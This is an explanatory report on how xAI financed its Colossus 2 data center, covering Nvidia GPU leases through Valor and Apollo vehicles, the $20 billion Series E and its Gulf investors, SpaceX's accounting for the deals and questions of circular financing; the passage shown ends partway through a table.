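# How xAI financed the Colossus 2 data center: the Nvidia chip leases, Gulf investors and the $20 billion Series E

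## Why did xAI need outside money to build Colossus 2?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a large language model, and since March 2025 it has also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Colossus 2 is the larger of the two data centers that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run Grok. The company did not earn enough to pay for it. In late 2025 and early 2026 xAI covered part of the cost by leasing Nvidia chips from an investment vehicle, and part by selling shares to investors that included Gulf state funds and Nvidia itself.

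As a private company, xAI did not have to publish accounts, so for most of this period outsiders relied on press reports and their own estimates. That changed after SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI on February 2, 2026. In May, SpaceX filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to US regulators before first selling shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which followed on June 3, also reports how many chips the company had running in Memphis and how quickly it had installed them.

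### What a gigawatt means in chips and dollars

The chips in Memphis are Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of processor developers use to train and run AI models. People in the industry usually measure a data center's size by its electrical power, because power and cooling limit how many GPUs it can run. At the first Colossus, in the shell of an existing factory, xAI had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs running within 122 days, with a computing load of about 130 megawatts (MW).

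A gigawatt is 1,000 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites by satellite. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, SpaceX reported about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors and about 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server around it. At that rate, a gigawatt runs a little over half a million processors.

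Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a page last updated in August, lists the site at 946 MW and a cost of $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. The ratio is almost the same for every earlier stage of the build, so the figures probably rest on a standard price per megawatt, and xAI's actual bills may have differed.

Very little of this money goes on the building. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that PitchBook, a financial data firm, saw a draft of the S-1 with a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. That comes to about $1.2 billion for 430 MW, which is far too low to include the chips. If both this figure and Epoch AI's are roughly right, GPUs and the equipment around them make up more than nine tenths of the cost. xAI could afford the building on its own but needed outside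 money for the equipment.

### What outsiders could see in September 2025

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, published an early account of the project. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the start to March 7, 2025, when xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres. By August 22, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site.

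Chillers are useful to count because nearly all the electricity a GPU uses becomes heat, which the site has to remove. Each chiller of this type handles somewhat under 2 MW, so 119 of them provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. The firm estimated that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

The method uses chillers to estimate how many GPUs a site could cool, but it can't show how many are installed, because a half-empty hall looks the same from above as a full one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledged this, noting a lag between a data center being ready and its GPUs running. They added that Nvidia had allocated the chips to xAI, but xAI still had to raise the money for them. They expected the whole project to cost tens of billions of dollars.

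SemiAnalysis could not estimate the power supply from satellite images of the Memphis site, which showed neither a substation nor turbines. xAI had put its generators across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power plant, and was running cables from there to the data center. Mississippi regulators had let it operate gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI rented many of these turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a New York-listed company that has to disclose its orders to investors. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW. Orders on that scale show that xAI is planning for a gigawatt, regardless of its current cooling capacity, and SemiAnalysis thought it would probably go past 1.5 gigawatts.

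### What xAI then built

SpaceX's figure for the first cluster supports the chiller count. It is 110,000 GB200s, the same number SemiAnalysis had published nine months earlier. Epoch AI dates that cluster to about October 2025, and SpaceX reported that it took 91 days to bring online. A second cluster, of 110,000 GB300s (a later Nvidia model) and 220 MW, took another 64 days. SpaceX was then planning a further phase of at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI believes that phase was in place by mid-June 2026, which brought its estimate to 946 MW. It projects 1,531 MW and a total cost of $58 billion in early 2027.

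Claims that Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt before then should be treated with caution. Musk announced this when Epoch AI's imagery showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" in SpaceX's filing is for March 31, 2026, and covers both Memphis sites. SpaceX calculated it by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by their rated power draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW for the first Colossus and 490 MW for Colossus 2 in early April, a total of 830 MW.

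That gap is within the error of the estimates. Epoch AI reports that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which would put Colossus 2 between about 680 and 1,320 MW today. Colossus 2 ranks second by power in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, behind a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

SpaceX's own spending roughly confirms that the cost was in the "tens of billions" of dollars. Its AI business, which contains xAI, recorded $26.5 billion of capital spending from the start of 2023 through March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites in early April add up to $31.5 billion. Some of the difference could be equipment that SpaceX had received but not yet paid for. The whole company owed $7.1 billion for such equipment at the end of 2025.

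### Why xAI could not simply borrow the money

In its May 2026 S-1, SpaceX reported xAI and X together as its AI segment. In 2025 that segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, and it spent $12.7 billion on capital projects.

Most of this revenue came from X rather than from sales of Grok. Advertising made up $1.8 billion, and the remaining $1.4 billion combines Grok sales with X's subscriptions and data licensing. In 2023 and 2024, substantially all of the segment's revenue came from X. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had similarly written in September 2025, before any accounts were public, that xAI had no meaningful outside revenue and that most of its rumored income consisted of transfers from X.

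The operating loss overstates how much cash the business was losing because it includes depreciation and stock-based pay. Without those items and restructuring charges, the segment lost $1.2 billion. Adding capital spending brings the total cash needed to about $14 billion for the year, before interest. Capital spending then accelerated, reaching $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

xAI had already borrowed $5 billion in June 2025. It issued $3 billion in secured notes due in 2030 that paid 12.5% a year, and took out a $1 billion loan at the same fixed rate and a $1 billion floating-rate loan at 7.25 percentage points above SOFR, the usual benchmark for dollar loans. X had about $12.5 billion of its own loans, so the two businesses together owed about $17.5 billion by the end of 2025, excluding leases.

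At 12.5% interest, borrowing the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimated would have cost xAI about $4.5 billion a year, more than the combined 2025 revenue of xAI and X. Probably no one would have lent that much on those terms.

xAI's high borrowing costs seem to have had more to do with the company than with the state of the market. In March 2026, a month after taking over xAI, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term funding) and used it to repay xAI's 12.5% notes and other debts. The interest rate was 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above the same benchmark, for an effective rate of 4.58% at the end of that month, and SpaceX pledged no collateral. The bridge loan falls due much sooner than xAI's debt did, which explains some of the difference in rates, but surely not most of it. SpaceX had a profitable satellite internet business,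 while xAI had nothing comparable to offer lenders in 2025.

Most of xAI's rivals avoided the problem by renting. OpenAI and Anthropic also lose money heavily, but their cloud partners pay for much of the construction and the chips, and recover the cost through long contracts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described these partners as happy to use their balance sheets to win the market. A company like Amazon can borrow cheaply against its other businesses, and the AI developer pays as it uses the machines. xAI had chosen to build and run its own sites. This was faster and probably reduced construction costs, but xAI had to find the capital itself.

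SemiAnalysis thought Musk was rich enough to pay for Colossus 2. It said he could get Tesla to invest or could himself borrow more against his Tesla and SpaceX shares, and it expected him to do whatever it took to keep up with OpenAI. But it acknowledged that nobody outside knew how much he had already borrowed, and it thought Gulf investors were a likely source of money as well. The SpaceX takeover suggests that SemiAnalysis was right to see Musk's other companies as the last resort, though it came after xAI had signed the first GPU leases and raised its Series E, the share sale it announced in January 2026.

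Outside customers came later still. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Memphis sites, an annual rate of more than four times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Lenders who knew of such a contract would have assessed Colossus 2 quite differently, but none could have counted on it in 2025.

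### Putting the assets in another company

The remaining option was for someone else to own the equipment. Companies usually arrange this through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns particular assets and borrows against them. The vehicle buys the GPUs with money from investors and lenders, then rents them to the company that needs them. The lenders have a claim on specific machines and the rent from them, so they don't have to compete with the company's other creditors for repayment. The company gets the chips without raising the purchase price upfront, but it still has to pay for them over several years, plus a return to the owners. xAI's vehicle was Valor Compute Infrastructure, managed by Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Musk.

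xAI had already done something similar with its power supply. About 240 MW of the turbines it had on order from Solaris were at the first Colossus. The other 900 MW or so were to belong to a joint venture in which Solaris holds 50.1% and xAI 49.9%, and which spent $112 million on equipment in the second quarter of 2025, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in Solaris's disclosures. The amounts are small beside the cost of the GPUs. The principle is much the same, though: a jointly owned company holds the assets, and xAI did not have to put up all the capital. In the S-1, SpaceX mentions a lease from an affiliate called Stateline that had not yet begun at the end of 2025, and this is probably the same venture.

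### Four sums of about $20 billion

Four different amounts in accounts of how xAI and SpaceX raised money happen to be about $20 billion. One is the total rent due under the Valor leases, which the news site SpaceWar puts at about $20.2 billion. The amounts overlap, so adding them would count some of the money more than once.

| Sum | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reported package | October 2025 | A plan, known from the press, to raise share capital and debt together, with the debt in a vehicle that would buy GPUs |
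| Series E | Announced January 6, 2026 | Money that investors paid for new shares in xAI |
| Valor lease payments | Due over the life of the leases | Rent that xAI owes for the GPUs |
| Bridge loan | March 2026 | A bank loan to SpaceX, which used most of it to repay older debts of xAI and X |

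## How do the Nvidia chip leases work, and what was signed?

In October 2025, news outlets reported a plan to raise about $20 billion for xAI's chips. A special-purpose vehicle would raise about $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt, buy Nvidia GPUs, and lease them to xAI for five years. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion.

Over the following six months, xAI signed three smaller leases, all with Valor Equity Partners, instead of one large one. At least two of the financing vehicles behind the leases raised about $5.4 billion each, roughly 65% of it debt. That share is close to the 62.5% in the October reports, so the financing structure seems to have changed less than the size of the deals.

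### How the money moves

The fullest account of one of these deals comes from its lender, Apollo (2026), a large American investment firm. Apollo announced on January 7 that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI). VCI was spending $5.4 billion on computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200s, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo said the deal supported xAI's second data center, which is Colossus 2, but did not say how many chips it covered. If VCI bought all 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster there, the price was about $49,000 per processor, including the equipment around it.

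The remaining $1.9 billion presumably came from the fund's investors. The lease is triple-net, meaning the xAI subsidiary pays for insurance, maintenance and taxes as well as rent, so the vehicle has few costs of its own. It uses the rent to pay its lenders first, then passes what is left to the fund's investors.

Antonio Gracias, who founded Valor and sits on SpaceX's board, described the fund as offering quarterly cash payments and "upside through ownership of the compute assets". The payments depend on xAI's rent, and the upside on the GPUs' residual value, which is what they will sell or rent for after the lease ends. Apollo called its loan "downside-protected". The lenders have a claim on the equipment, and the investors' $1.9 billion absorbs losses before the lenders lose anything.

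Nvidia invested in VCI and also bought xAI shares in the Series E. Apollo called Nvidia an "anchor Limited Partner" in VCI, meaning a large early investor that does not run the fund. Apollo did not disclose how much Nvidia put into VCI, so it is unclear how Nvidia split the reported $2 billion between the two investments, or whether it invested that much at all.

### Which lease is the $5.4 billion deal?

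SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing of June 1, 2026, lists the dates and total payments for all three leases, but not what the vehicles paid for the equipment. The purchase prices below come from Apollo and press reports. CTC, a subsidiary of xAI, is the lessee in all three leases.

| Lease | Signed | Total payments | Price of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 12, 2025; amended November 10 | $6,986 million | $5.4 billion |
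| Second | January 2026; amended February 18 | $6,633 million | $5.3 billion to $5.4 billion |
| Third | April 24, 2026 | $6,587 million | Not given by SpaceX |

Of the $20.2 billion total, CTC had paid $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026.

Apollo's January announcement almost certainly concerns the first lease. Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips* relays a report by the technology news site The Information that Apollo had lent $3.5 billion to a similar vehicle in November 2025. SpaceX says CTC completed the first transaction that month. The chip type also fits, since xAI used GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus 2 and GB300s in the second.

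SpaceX's accounts support the match. By the end of 2025 it had paid $885 million on the first lease and still owed $4,507 million, a total of about $5.4 billion. Some of the $885 million may have been interest, in which case the original debt was a little lower, though not below about $5.3 billion.

*VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a later Apollo summary sheet for investors, dates a $3.5 billion financing and a $5.4 billion GPU purchase to February 2026. This is probably the second lease, which was almost the same size as the first. The vehicle's notes (debt securities) mature on February 18, 2031, exactly five years after CTC and Valor amended that lease. Apollo also mentions a guarantee from SpaceX, which had not yet bought xAI when the first deal closed.

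The press figures for February were slightly lower. Longport put the second vehicle's total at about $5.3 billion, and Private Equity Wire's *Apollo and xAI close to $3.4bn financing for AI chip capacity* gave the same loan size as Longport. Both relied on The Information, so they count as one source, and both described a deal that had not closed. SpaceX's debt to Valor rose by $4.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as the first lease had added, so a second purchase of around $5.4 billion is plausible.

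Only the first lease has an explicit link to Colossus 2. In its notes on all three leases, SpaceX described the equipment only as "AI infrastructure hardware". The second lease roughly fits the timing of the site's second cluster, but this does not establish that the equipment went there.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses assumed terms. Suppose a vehicle buys $5.4 billion of chips and leases them to xAI, which pays 15% upfront and the rest in 60 equal monthly payments at 10% annual interest. The upfront payment is $810 million, which leaves $4.59 billion to finance. The monthly payment is

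payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the amount financed, r is the monthly interest rate (10% ÷ 12) and n is the number of payments. This gives about $98 million a month. Over five years xAI pays about $6.7 billion in all, or $1.3 billion more than the chips cost.

Early payments contain more interest than later ones, so the balance falls slowly at first. If xAI stops paying, the vehicle can take back the chips and sell them or lease them to someone else. The last column below shows the percentage of their original price the chips must then bring in to cover the balance, ignoring the cost of moving and selling them.

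| Months paid | Still owed | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.6 billion | 85% |
| 12 | $3.8 billion | 71% |
| 24 | $3.0 billion | 56% |
| 36 | $2.1 billion | 39% |
| 48 | $1.1 billion | 21% |

After two years, xAI has paid about $3.2 billion and still owes about $3.0 billion. The vehicle recovers its money only if two-year-old GPUs are worth at least 56% of what it paid for them. That depends heavily on how quickly Nvidia's newer chips reduce the value of the old ones.

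The assumptions are reasonably close to the real leases. CTC paid $885 million, or about 16% of the purchase price, within three months of signing the first lease. It paid another $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026, about twice what equal monthly payments on the leases then in effect would have totaled. Both figures suggest the leases required large early payments.

The total payments also give a rough estimate of the interest rates. If each of the first two leases covered $5.4 billion of equipment and followed the example's schedule, the rates were about 12.4% on the first and 9.8% on the second. The $66 million of interest expense that SpaceX recorded for 2025 is consistent with the 12.4% rate. That lease began in November, and a $4.5 billion debt at 12.4% accumulates $66 million of interest in about six weeks.

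The first lease was probably no cheaper for xAI than its 12.5% notes, though it raised much more money. The second lease looks cheaper, most likely because SpaceX took over xAI on February 2, two weeks before CTC and Valor amended the terms.

The vehicle's lenders accepted a lower rate than this. The notes that Apollo arranged for the second vehicle pay a fixed 7.375%, and a rating agency privately rated them investment grade, the category for relatively safe debt. The difference between 7.375% and what xAI pays goes to the fund's investors, who bear the first losses, and to the cost of running the vehicle.

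### Why SpaceX records the leases as debt

Valor's vehicles legally own the GPUs, but SpaceX accounts for the deal as a failed sale-leaseback. This means it keeps the GPUs on its books as its own assets and records the money from Valor as a loan.

Under US accounting rules, a company that sells an asset and leases it back can record a sale only if the buyer really gains control of the asset. The rules treat some leases, called finance leases, as close to a purchase by the lessee. If the leaseback is one of these, the seller has effectively kept the asset, so there was no sale. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these tests:

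- The lessee becomes the owner at the end.
- The lessee has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease runs for most of the asset's remaining useful life. Companies commonly use 75% as the threshold.
- The payments, discounted to their value today, are worth nearly all of the asset's price. The usual threshold is 90%.
- The asset is so specialized that the owner could not use it for anything else afterwards.

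SpaceX reported that the leasebacks completed in November 2025 and January 2026 would have been finance leases, so the deals did not count as sales in its accounts. It did not say which test they met, but the payment test is a strong candidate. If the first lease followed the schedule in the example, the present value of its payments would be at least 90% of $5.4 billion at any discount rate up to about 18%, and xAI had borrowed at 12.5% a few months earlier. A five-year lease also meets the 75% test if the GPUs have a useful life of about six and a half years or less.

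The term "leaseback" differs from the October reports, which described the vehicle as buying GPUs and leasing them to xAI. Apollo similarly describes the vehicle in the second deal as buying directly from the manufacturer, but SpaceX's accounts treat CTC as the seller. Both descriptions can be correct, because the accounting treatment depends on who controlled the equipment before the lease began, regardless of who held legal title. The first cluster was running by about October 2025, a month before CTC completed the first transaction, so xAI may well have had those GPUs in its data center before the vehicle paid for them.

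Because the transactions did not qualify as sales for accounting purposes, SpaceX keeps the equipment on its balance sheet and records the money it received as debt. That debt was $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 and $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026, when it made up 30% of SpaceX's total debt and finance leases. The March figure covers two leases and excludes payments on the third, which CTC signed in April.

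The treatment also affects how SpaceX reports the cost. It records depreciation on the GPUs and interest on the debt, which came to $186 million for the first quarter of 2026. With an ordinary operating lease, it would record rent as an operating expense instead. SpaceX leaves depreciation and interest out of its preferred measure of the AI segment's results, which showed a loss of only $1.2 billion for 2025. That measure therefore includes none of the cost of these leases, although investors can still see the debt.

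Fortune has reported that SpaceX's auditor forced the company to account for the leases this way. That would suggest SpaceX or xAI had hoped to keep the debt off the balance sheet. SpaceX's notes give the classification but not how the company and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, arrived at it.

### The December 2026 lease

SpaceX has since arranged a much larger lease without Valor. On October 26, 2026, it disclosed that Apollo had committed about $40 billion of chip financing, with each lease to run a little over five years from delivery, according to The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). It signed the lease on December 1 with a lessor managed by an Apollo affiliate, and published the terms on December 4 in a Form 8-K, which listed US companies file after important events.

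*SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) sets out the main terms. The lessor will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment in batches. SpaceX pays 15% of each batch before the lessor buys it, up to about $7.7 billion in total. It repays the rest, up to $43.6 billion, over about five years per batch. Each quarter it pays one-nineteenth of the financed cost, plus interest at an average rate of about 8.28%.

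These terms are harder on SpaceX than the October ones, which required no upfront payment and spread the principal over 20 quarters. The increase in size, however, is smaller than it looks. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) contrasts the new figure with a $44 billion financing that Apollo and Goldman Sachs had priced earlier. The new lease finances almost exactly that amount, so both figures probably refer to the same financing, with SpaceX's own 15% making up the difference.

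If all the equipment were in place at once, SpaceX would pay about $3.2 billion in the first quarter and less each quarter after that as interest falls. Total payments would be about $60 billion, or 1.18 times the price of the equipment, compared with 1.29 times on the first Valor lease. After two years, SpaceX would owe about 49% of the purchase price, compared with 56% in the worked example, because it repays principal faster.

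SpaceX can make such payments much more easily than xAI could in 2025. The segment that now sells its computing capacity, Grok and the coding tool Cursor had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the AI segment's revenue for all of 2025.

Under the new lease, SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum once it has made all its payments, so it will keep any residual value. Gracias, by contrast, had offered Valor's investors a gain from owning the chips. Second Order by TKN notes that SpaceX has not yet disclosed how it will account for the lease. An option to buy at a nominal price would normally make it a finance lease, so it will probably appear as debt too.

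Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* that the equipment will use Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, and that SpaceX expects the first deliveries in the first half of 2027. SpaceX will choose the data centers but has not named any, so this lease can't yet be counted toward the cost of Colossus 2.

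## Who paid for the $20 billion Series E, and how much came from the Gulf?

The leases covered only part of what xAI needed, and it raised much of the rest by selling shares. On January 6, 2026, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion in its Series E funding round, exceeding its $15 billion target.

The two known amounts are the $2 billion Tesla committed and the $3 billion invested by Humain, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. State funds from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also took part, but xAI did not disclose how much they invested. Gulf investors therefore supplied at least $3 billion, about 15% of the round, and possibly much more.

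### What xAI announced and what it left out

xAI named eight investors. Six of them were financial investors: Valor Equity Partners, which also manages the chip leases; the investment firms StepStone Group, Fidelity Management & Research Company and Baron Capital Group; the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund; and MGX, a UAE state fund. xAI called the other two, Nvidia and Cisco Investments, "strategic investors", a term for companies with a business interest in the firm as well as a financial one. It also mentioned other partners without naming them.

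The company planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure, AI products and research. It didn't say how much would go to each, so the share that went into Colossus 2 is unknown. At the early 2026 rate, $20 billion would have covered about eight months of the AI segment's capital spending.

xAI also did not break the round down by investor or into debt and equity, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. That leaves the split of Nvidia's money between xAI shares and VCI unknown.

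The announcement did not include a valuation either. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts the valuation at $230 billion, including the new money. On that basis, the Series E investors bought just under 9% of xAI. They paid $75.46 a share, more than twice the Series D price of $36.56 earlier in 2025.

Tesla's part became public three weeks later, on January 28, according to *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* (Mathews, 2026). The purchase needed regulatory approval, and Tesla did not receive its shares until March 12, according to SpaceX. By then SpaceX had taken over xAI, so Tesla got SpaceX shares instead. xAI had described the round as complete more than two months before this investment closed.

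SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, helped fund xAI before Tesla did. It held about 55 million shares of xAI's Series D, which would have cost about $2 billion at the issue price.

### Was this the October money again?

The package reported in October 2025 was also worth about $20 billion, most of it debt, so xAI may have announced the same money twice. If the Series E had included that debt, xAI would have raised far less new money than it seemed to.

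The Series E was entirely equity. xAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, described it that way in *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026), and SpaceX's accounts list it as preferred stock, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is wound up. At the end of 2025, xAI was authorized to issue 265.0 million of these shares, which at $75.46 each come to almost exactly $20 billion.

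The accounts also show that xAI had sold most of the Series E shares before it announced the round. By December 31 it had issued 179.2 million, worth $13.5 billion.

SpaceX's figures for share sales cover the combined company, but the preferred stock issued in 2025 was all from xAI's fundraising rather than SpaceX's. The total of $17,898 million is exactly the sum of xAI's Series D ($4,388 million) and Series E ($13,510 million).

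The accounts do not give the number of Series E shares xAI sold in January, but it can be estimated from SpaceX's takeover of xAI. SpaceX exchanged xAI's Series B, C, D and E shares for its own Class A shares. The xAI shares outstanding at the end of December would have become about 832 million SpaceX shares, adjusted for a later stock split, but SpaceX reported 886 million. The difference implies that xAI sold about 75 million more Series E shares in January for $5.7 billion, bringing the round to $19.2 billion. If SpaceX counted Tesla's shares separately, the total is $21.2 billion.

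Either figure is close to the announced $20 billion, so there is no room for the lease debt.

The equity in the two plans may still overlap. The first two Valor vehicles seem to have needed only about $3.8 billion of equity in total, about half the $7.5 billion reported in October. Some investors who had considered the October package may have bought Series E shares instead. Bloomberg Law reported that the round had been in the works for months and linked it to Nvidia's planned $2 billion, which suggests that the two negotiations were connected.

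### The Gulf investors one by one

Several Gulf investors had backed Musk's companies before the Series E. Some had owned part of Twitter, now X, and received xAI shares when xAI bought it. Others had invested in xAI directly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report the earlier stakes below, except for Oman's, which Forge Global lists without an amount.

| Investor | Earlier stake | Known part in the Series E |
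|---|---|---|
| Qatar Investment Authority | $375 million in Twitter; took part in xAI's Series C | Named by xAI, amount undisclosed |
| MGX (UAE state fund) | Took part in the Series C | Named by xAI, amount undisclosed |
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | $1.9 billion in Twitter; $800 million in xAI | Not named |
| Vy Capital (UAE, privately owned) | $700 million toward Musk's purchase of Twitter; took part in the Series C | Not named |
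| Public Investment Fund (PIF, Saudi Arabia) | Indirect, through its 16.87% of Kingdom Holding | Indirect, through Humain |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | None known | $3 billion |
| Oman Investment Authority | Amount and date unknown | Not named |

Most of the earlier money went into Twitter shares, not GPUs. Kingdom Holding already owned its $1.9 billion stake in Twitter when Musk took the company private in 2022, and kept it. Vy Capital's $700 million helped Musk buy out other shareholders. These investors ended up owning part of xAI, but only their purchases of new xAI shares gave it cash for data centers.

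The earlier xAI investments did provide cash. QIA, MGX and Vy Capital bought Series C shares in 2024 at $21.65 each, and by the time of the Series E those shares were worth about three and a half times as much. That gave the investors good reason to stay on friendly terms with Musk, but it doesn't show how much QIA and MGX added in the Series E.

Kingdom Holding and Vy Capital may also have bought Series E shares. Forge Global includes both in its general list of xAI's investors, which doesn't show whether they joined this round. They could be among the partners xAI mentioned but didn't name.

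The PIF owns 16.87% of Kingdom Holding, which corresponds to only about $455 million of that company's $2.7 billion in earlier stakes. The Saudi state contributed more through Humain, which announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in the Series E shortly before the SpaceX takeover. That would have bought about 40 million shares. The estimate above counts every Series E share outstanding at the takeover, so the $20 billion probably includes Humain's money.

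When SpaceX bought xAI, xAI's Gulf shareholders became part-owners of a company that holds US security clearances and works on classified government programs. They have little formal say in how it is run, because the Class A shares they received carry one vote each and SpaceX expected Musk to control about 82% of the votes after its stock-market listing.

SpaceX did not list any Gulf investor among the holders of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, but this only weakly limits how large their stakes could be. All 265 million authorized Series E shares would convert into about 190 million SpaceX shares, less than 3% of Class A, so a single fund could have bought the entire round without appearing on the list.

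### Did the Saudi deal that SemiAnalysis expected happen?

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis had heard that xAI might raise as much as $40 billion. It cited a Financial Times report that xAI was preparing to raise tens of billions of dollars at a valuation close to $200 billion, with the PIF playing a large role. SemiAnalysis expected Saudi investors to fund xAI, and xAI to spend that money on a large data center in the kingdom, for which it identified a likely site.

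The prediction that Saudi capital and a Saudi data center would come together was broadly right. In November 2025, xAI and Humain, a company owned by the PIF, announced plans for a data center of about 500 MW in Saudi Arabia. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI within the next three months.

The scale was smaller than the forecast suggested. The Series E raised $20 billion, half of the rumored $40 billion. Even with the roughly $10.8 billion of equipment in the first two Valor leases, the total was about $31 billion. Humain's 15% share of the round was substantial, but too small to make the financing Saudi-led. The planned data center would be only about half as large as Colossus 2 is now, by Epoch AI's estimate.

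It is also unclear whether the Saudi money will pay for the Saudi site. xAI did not mention Saudi Arabia when it listed its uses for the Series E. Cash from a share sale normally goes into a company's general funds, so Humain's $3 billion could equally have gone to Memphis.

Investors accepted a $230 billion valuation for xAI, higher than SemiAnalysis expected. SemiAnalysis had thought most investors would struggle to justify valuing xAI above Anthropic, and that even the reported $200 billion would be a challenge.

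### What the Series E shares became

The investors held xAI shares only briefly, because SpaceX bought the company less than a month after the Series E announcement. Sacra, a private-company research firm, cites a Reuters report that the acquisition valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares.

SpaceX also paid $2.9 billion in cash, according to its filing, although Sacra describes the deal as all-stock. Eligible people who worked for xAI could choose $75.46 a share instead of SpaceX stock. That matches the Series E price, so the new investors apparently made no gain on the takeover itself. The difference between $230 billion and $250 billion probably comes from counting more shares, such as those promised to employees, rather than from a higher share price.

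SpaceX then split its stock five-for-one on May 4 and went public in June. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, dated June 5, gives an expected US offering price of $135. The table follows $1 billion of Series E shares through these steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Series E purchase | $1 billion ÷ $75.46 | 13.25 million xAI shares |
| Takeover, February 2026 | × 0.1433 | 1.90 million SpaceX shares |
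| Stock split, May 2026 | × 5 | 9.50 million SpaceX shares |
| Value at the expected offering price | × $135 | $1.28 billion |

Tesla's holding confirms the calculation. Its $2 billion investment became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, or about 9.5 million per $1 billion. On the same terms, Humain's $3 billion became about 28.5 million shares, worth $3.8 billion at $135 each.

That is a paper gain of 28% in about five months. A Series E investor breaks even at a SpaceX share price of about $105, and each $1 change in the share price changes the value of a $1 billion investment by $9.5 million.

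The investors had bought preferred stock in an AI company but ended up with ordinary shares in a business that earned only 17% of its 2025 revenue from AI and X. They gave up the right to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company failed, but they no longer depended on xAI alone to get their money back.

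## Is the financing circular, and who loses if it fails?

Part of the financing is circular. Nvidia invested in both the vehicle that bought its chips and the company that uses them, so some of its money came back as sales. But if Nvidia invested $2 billion, as news outlets reported, that money covered less than a fifth of the equipment in the first two leases. SpaceX also has two large tenants, Anthropic and Google, which now pay it far more than the Valor leases cost. If they leave, SpaceX would still owe the rent on the chips, so its shareholders would take the first losses.

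Critics who call such deals circular often mean that the supplier is paying for its own sales, that those sales make demand look larger than it is, and that lenders and shareholders will lose money when the demand disappears. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

### Did Nvidia pay for its own sales?

Jim Chanos, a short seller who bet against Enron before it collapsed, compared Nvidia's investments in its customers to the vendor financing of the telecom boom. Around 2000, suppliers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet carriers, which spent it on the suppliers' equipment. When many of the carriers went bankrupt, the suppliers lost the loans and the customers.

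Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It denied relying on vendor financing to increase its revenue and said its investments in other companies were small relative to its sales.

The table below tests this for xAI. It assumes that Nvidia invested $2 billion and earned a 73% gross margin, about what it reported for the quarter to October 2025. Other companies supply some of the equipment, so the table gives a range, from Nvidia receiving half of the purchase price to receiving all of it.

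| Purchases that Nvidia's money supported | Nvidia's share of the cost | Nvidia's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (the whole October 2025 plan) | 10% | $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion |
| $10.8 billion (the first two leases) | 19% | $3.9 billion to $7.9 billion |
| $5.7 billion (if Nvidia's money was all equity in the vehicles) | 35% | $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion |

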